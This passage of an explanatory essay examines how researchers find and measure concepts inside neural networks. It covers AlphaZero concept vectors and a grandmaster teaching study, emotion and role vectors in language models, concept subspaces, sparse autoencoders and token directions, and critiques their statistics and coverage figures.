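In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) tried to find such unfamiliar ideas and teach them to people. They write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. The probes above study the overlap of the two, while Schut and colleagues looked for M − H, the knowledge only the machine has. They include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge in M − H, so a concept can qualify even if players already know all the ideas it combines.

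They looked for ideas that motivate a plan, which means a sequence of moves. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let zₜ⁺ be the latent vector after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the vector at the same point in a rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

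The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most entries to zero. The computation needs a positive margin between the two sides of the inequality, since otherwise v = 0 would satisfy every condition. The researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which gave more conditions. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

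Finding such a vector proves little by itself. A plan gives at most a few hundred conditions, while the main latent space has 16,384 dimensions, so some vector will satisfy all the conditions unless the differences between the lines are linearly dependent. This is true even if AlphaZero preferred the line for reasons that apply nowhere else. Schut and colleagues recognise that many of their candidates may fit only one position or represent known concepts, so the result depends heavily on how they filter the candidates.

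To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers first compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept positions where the two chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one.

### Teachability

The first filter tested whether a concept helps another player. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, where the same inequalities hold. The other player, or student, was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

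As a control, the researchers trained the same student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less on the concept's test positions than a student trained on prototypes, so the prototypes have something in common that a network can learn. But the prototype-trained student also did better on random test positions, so some of its advantage came from generally better training material rather than the particular concept.

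### Novelty

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the latent vectors spanned. In the last block of the network's main body, vectors from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857 directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw inputs spanned nearly the same number of directions, 730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's, which the researchers take as evidence that the gap isn't caused by greater variety in AlphaZero's positions.

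They then scored each concept vector by how well the two sets of directions could rebuild it:

novelty = ‖v − P_H v‖² − ‖v − P_A v‖²

P_H v is the closest approximation to v using k directions from human games, and P_A v is the closest using k directions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

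A concept needs only a positive score to pass, which is a weak requirement. Suppose v has length one, and the human directions leave an error of 0.30 while AlphaZero's leave 0.25. The concept passes with a novelty of 0.05, even though 70% of its squared length lies in the space spanned by human games. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's own games, which probably biases the comparison in their favour.

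More fundamentally, H in this test consists of AlphaZero's activations on positions that people reached, so it does not directly measure what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it in real games because it is too risky, in which case it would look novel. AlphaZero might also detect something in ordinary human positions that no human has noticed, and the filter could reject it as familiar.

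### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test used people. The four participants were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, choosing a move in each position.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
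3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
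| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, apparently by dividing the one extra puzzle by 16.)

All four players improved, but the first player accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a difference that could easily be luck. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

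Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and any set of changes that fits the reported totals has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not about 7 as the reported figures imply. This is still decent evidence that the players did better in the third phase.

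It is less clear why the grandmasters did better, because the study describes no control group of players. The study used random positions as a comparison for the AI student, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles before taking the same final test. After a dozen solutions, a player might simply learn that the natural move is usually wrong and that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming may explain part of the gain, but argue that elite players should be less susceptible to it because they already look for non-obvious ideas.

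That is plausible, but a fairly small design change could have tested it. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could have also tested each player on puzzles from a concept that only another player had studied. Equal improvement on those puzzles would point to general practice, while a larger gain on the studied concepts would suggest that players had learned the concepts themselves. There seems to be no published replication yet. Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

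### Putting the new concepts into words

One concept shows how hard it is to decide whether an idea lies outside the human vocabulary. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop on g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour matters when AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White then stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

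The players described ideas like this as "something new" and "not natural", but the previous paragraph explains the plan in ordinary chess terms. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that this is typical of chess, where the existing vocabulary is roughly enough for any single position, whereas a single problem in mathematics may require a new concept.

Schut and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that any description in words will resemble known ideas because words come from known ideas. They also claim that their vector captures what several positions share, which is harder to put into words than the explanation of one position. They describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which could fit many chess games, and they admit that the exact common element is unclear. Using a graph,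 they linked the vector to human-labelled concepts and found connections to "space" and "recapture", which hint at its meaning but do not define it.

So people may be able to explain each position and still lack a name for the group. A good name would help someone choose the right move in a position they hadn't seen. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses this idea to score explanations by how well their motifs generalise to new positions. Language models scored poorly when asked for explanations directly, and often mentioned surface features of the board. The paper's method, BinProp, nearly tripled the average score by having the models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other.

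Like the search for concept vectors, BinProp contrasts a better line of play with a worse one, but it produces words and never examines a network's activations. A motif that generalises well might therefore describe good chess without matching any direction in AlphaZero. Researchers could check for a match by testing whether positions that fit the motif also satisfy the inequalities of one of Schut and colleagues' vectors.

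## Language models, chosen vectors and learned dictionaries

Unlike AlphaZero, which trained without human games, language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may well represent many of the concepts that people have words for. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Each layer takes this vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds to it. The model uses the vector after the last layer to score every possible next token. The latent space of these vectors has thousands of dimensions, but the model may store more concepts than that, which would change what a coverage figure means.

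### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its latent space has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so they partly overlap. The network still works despite the overlap because only a few features are active at once. For example, a sentence about bridges is rarely also about kidney disease.

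Suppose a latent space has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

In a toy example, three features, "bridge", "poem" and "tax", have vectors f₁, f₂ and −f₁ − f₂ in a plane. Exactly one feature is active at a time, always with strength 1, and all three are equally common. An analyst has vectors for bridge and poem but has never thought of tax. The two vectors aren't parallel, so they span the whole plane, and their variance coverage is 100%. Yet the analyst has no name for the tax inputs, which make up a third of the total. The projection rebuilds the tax vector perfectly, but as "minus one bridge and minus one poem".

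Using only one vector doesn't make the measure more informative. The activations in this example vary equally in every direction, so any single direction covers 50% of the variance, whether or not it means anything. Inputs about bridges produce only a third of the variance, but the "bridge" vector covers half because the other two features overlap with it.

One remedy is to let concepts contribute only in zero or positive amounts, since a text can't be about bridges to a negative degree. The analyst's best approximation of the tax vector is then zero, which correctly leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

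In a larger layer with ten times as many features as dimensions, a list can likewise reach 100% coverage while containing only a tenth of the features. Low coverage still shows that a list leaves variance unexplained.

### 171 words for emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

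The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran PCA on emotionally neutral text and removed the leading components, which accounted for 50% of that text's variance, from every vector. This is a sensible way to isolate emotions, but it deliberately discards the directions in which ordinary text varies most. The researchers made the vectors to study emotions and were not trying to represent everything in the layer.

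Similar emotions had similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm set to find ten groups put joy with excitement and sadness with grief. The first principal component of the vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the second roughly followed their intensity. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the two components correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and suspect that an ordinary text embedding model would show much the same structure.

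The first component accounted for 26% of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors, and the second for 15%. Neither figure measures how much of the layer's variance the vectors cover.

The vectors do affect the model's output. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

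They also looked for a direction that tracks what a character feels but doesn't show. A classifier trained on five kinds of dialogue picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind, compared with 7% for guessing. But its highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents contained little emotion, and they suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. If the model represents hidden emotions, they think it may do so nonlinearly, or by drawing on earlier tokens when needed. In either case, adding another vector to the list would not capture those emotions.

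### 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured coverage of the latent space in *The Assistant Axis*. They wanted to map the characters that a language model can play, including the helpful assistant it plays by default. They worked with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to develop a list of 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive". They then studied three other models, all with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

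For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions to play the part. Another language model judged how fully each answer was in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers that passed this check, making separate vectors for answers that stayed fully in role and answers in which the model still called itself an AI. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

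PCA needed only 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama to capture 70% of the variance among these vectors. The first component was much the same in all three models, with ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, close to the default assistant.

Lu and colleagues measured coverage on 18,777 responses from a collection of real chats. The components of the role vectors explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the responses.

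These figures don't conflict with the 70%, which is a share of the differences between roles, but they are harder to interpret on their own. If they include all the components, several hundred for each model, some of the coverage comes from the number of dimensions alone, so they should be compared with a random baseline like the one for the network controllers. A pirate talks about ships and a poet writes in verse, so role vectors probably contain some content and syntax, and some of the covered variance may have little to do with character.

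Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is "likely incomplete" and probably misses some dimensions of character. They think the small number of components suggests that they captured the important dimensions. This is weak evidence, because the number depends on which roles they listed. A list of 275 office jobs might produce even fewer components, even though it would leave out roles such as ghost and bard.

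A second list, of 240 character traits, provides better evidence. Its first component also separated traits expected of an assistant, such as "conscientious" and "calm", from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter". But the researchers also wrote this list with Claude Sonnet 4, so both lists could have the same gaps.

### One concept, several subspaces

The emotion and role vectors are both based on averages, and a different method could have given the same words different directions. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, by Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, offers a way to compare such methods. An analyst estimates a subspace for a concept, then measures its retention and leakage. Retention is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the concept from the part of the activations inside the subspace. Leakage, which has a different meaning here than for bottleneck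 models, is the accuracy of a second classifier trained on what is left after removing the subspace. A subspace contains a concept well if retention is as high as in the full latent space and leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

These measures can disagree, as in the earlier example, where a timestamp on a photograph raises only the first of two activations and lighting changes both. If half the photographs have a timestamp and lighting is normally distributed, the best classifier that uses both activations is right 80% of the time. The table compares three ways of assigning a subspace to "timestamp".

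| Method | Accuracy inside (retention) | Accuracy outside (leakage) | Variance coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Difference in averages | 69% | 50% | 56% |
| LEACE | 80% | 50% | 56% |

The classifier's direction retains all the information about the timestamp, but removing it leaves part of the timestamp's effect behind. Removing the difference in averages eliminates that effect completely, but this direction can't cancel the lighting on its own. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, assigns the concept the same line as the difference in averages. But it projects each vector onto that line at a slant instead of at right angles, so it can use the second activation to correct for lighting.

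The last column matters most for judging a concept list. Every row uses the same concept and network, but the concept covers either 17% or 56% of the variance, depending on the estimation method. Analysts therefore need to report the method with any coverage figure.

Naowarat and colleagues found a similar difference in BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with 2 genders and 28 professions. Classifier weights and LEACE both gave subspaces with full retention for each concept. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost no information about the concept that a linear classifier could use, but removing the classifier's subspace left a lot. BERT therefore stores this information redundantly, and more than one subspace could be said to represent "gender".

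LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it, and the researchers found substantial leakage on new data from HuBERT, a speech model. A subspace for "speaker" estimated from 40 voices worked poorly for 40 new voices. Using 1,172 voices helped only a little when the subspace still had 40 dimensions. Enlarging the subspace, up to 700 dimensions, helped steadily, but it also captured more information about the speech sounds themselves. When a concept has no fixed list of values, a subspace may have to include more information about other concepts to capture it more completely.

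### A dictionary learned from the activations

Superposition suggests that a list should be allowed more directions than the layer has dimensions, as long as it uses only a few at a time. Sparse autoencoders do this with directions that they learn. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is a latent vector with D entries, and z is a longer list with M entries, one for each direction in the dictionary. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then sets any negative entries to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and the b terms are constants. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. In the example with bridges, poems and tax, a dictionary with M = 3 and K = 1 can rebuild every vector exactly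 and give each feature its own entry, while PCA could provide only two directions.

The unexplained variance of a sparse autoencoder is

average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average latent vector. If the activations have a total variance of 10 and the average squared error is 2, for example, then 20% is unexplained. Unlike the remainder of a subspace, this share doesn't automatically fall to zero once the dictionary has as many directions as the layer has dimensions, because each vector can use only K of them. But raising K usually lowers it, at the price of a longer description for every token. A figure for unexplained variance therefore means little without the value of K.

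The entries in a learned dictionary also have no names at first. There are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually proposes the names, as one did for some discovered image concepts. It compares texts that activate an entry strongly with texts that don't. To check a name, researchers have a language model mark which of a further set of texts contain the proposed concept, then compare these labels with the entry's activations. An entry can fail this check and still help to reconstruct the network's activations, so the entries that pass may explain much less of the variance than the whole dictionary does.

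### Finding concepts and acting on them

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which they did not beat simpler methods. The first used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the dictionary entries did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The second used 500 concepts, and four simpler methods were better at detecting them. Asking a model to write about a chosen concept also worked better than raising the matching dictionary entry. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

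Peng and colleagues argue that these tests applied sparse autoencoders to the wrong kind of task. In each test, the researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or use it. Other methods have an advantage there, partly because a rebuilt vector can't contain more information than the original. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher has a question but doesn't know which concept answers it. The concept itself doesn't have to be new, unlike the ideas sought in the chess research. It may be as familiar as surprise, and the discovery may be only that surprise predicts which headlines people click on.

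One of their examples is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a dictionary entry for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. To find this with a prepared list of concepts, a researcher would have had to guess that "rabbit" belonged on it.

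They also argue that an unreliable entry does less harm in this kind of work. Once an entry has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept and check whether the pattern holds, without using the dictionary again. If an entry for "surprise" misses half of the surprising headlines, the new labels will correct the mistake. In detection, the same fault would directly lower accuracy.

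Peng and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, involve concepts that researchers already know. They reply that many valuable questions involve concepts researchers don't yet know, including which features of a job application affect a model's hiring decision. The second objection is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp. They largely accept this, since newer studies report better results with known concepts too.

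The division is useful, but their argument about checking applies only to concepts that the dictionary suggests. Researchers can use new data to reject a false suggestion, but this check can't reveal a concept missing from the dictionary. A dictionary can therefore help them discover concepts and still be incomplete.

### Words the model is ready to say

A language model's vocabulary of tokens is already a large list of human words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a direction for every token, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones, then averaged over positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for that layer. The matrix W_U turns final vectors into token scores,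 and each row of the product W_U J is the direction for one token. On average across many contexts, adding a little of the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely to say "soccer" now or later.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so these directions may span the entire latent space. If they do, the list's variance coverage under the projection formula is 100%, which is as uninformative as it was for bridges and poems.

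The researchers instead rebuild each latent vector as a sum of a few token directions with only positive weights. They added directions until another one helped no more than a random direction would, typically at about 25 directions in the middle layers. These token directions explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

A small part of a concept vector can have a large effect on what a language model says. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for many concepts by taking a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" each one and subtracting an average over other concepts. They split each vector into a part built from 16 token directions, which held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and used each part to try to replace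 the model's choice with another. When both parts were scaled to the same strength, the token-direction part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The method favours the first part to some extent, because the researchers defined the token directions by their effect on the model's words. A separate test suggests that the directions matter for more than naming things. When the researchers removed the ten most active token directions over a wide range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step reasoning questions, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a passage. The importance of these directions therefore depends on the task, which a single variance figure can't show.

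The other 90% or more of the variance may partly reflect ideas that people can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's entries aligned with the token directions. Most of the other entries concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping. People can often describe such features, although few would think to list them as concepts.

But syntax probably doesn't explain why about 93% of each concept vector lay outside the token directions. The prompts for these vectors differed only in the concept they named, so subtracting the average should have removed most of the effect of their shared wording. Some of the 93% may represent related ideas that the basic method can't capture because they take several tokens to write.
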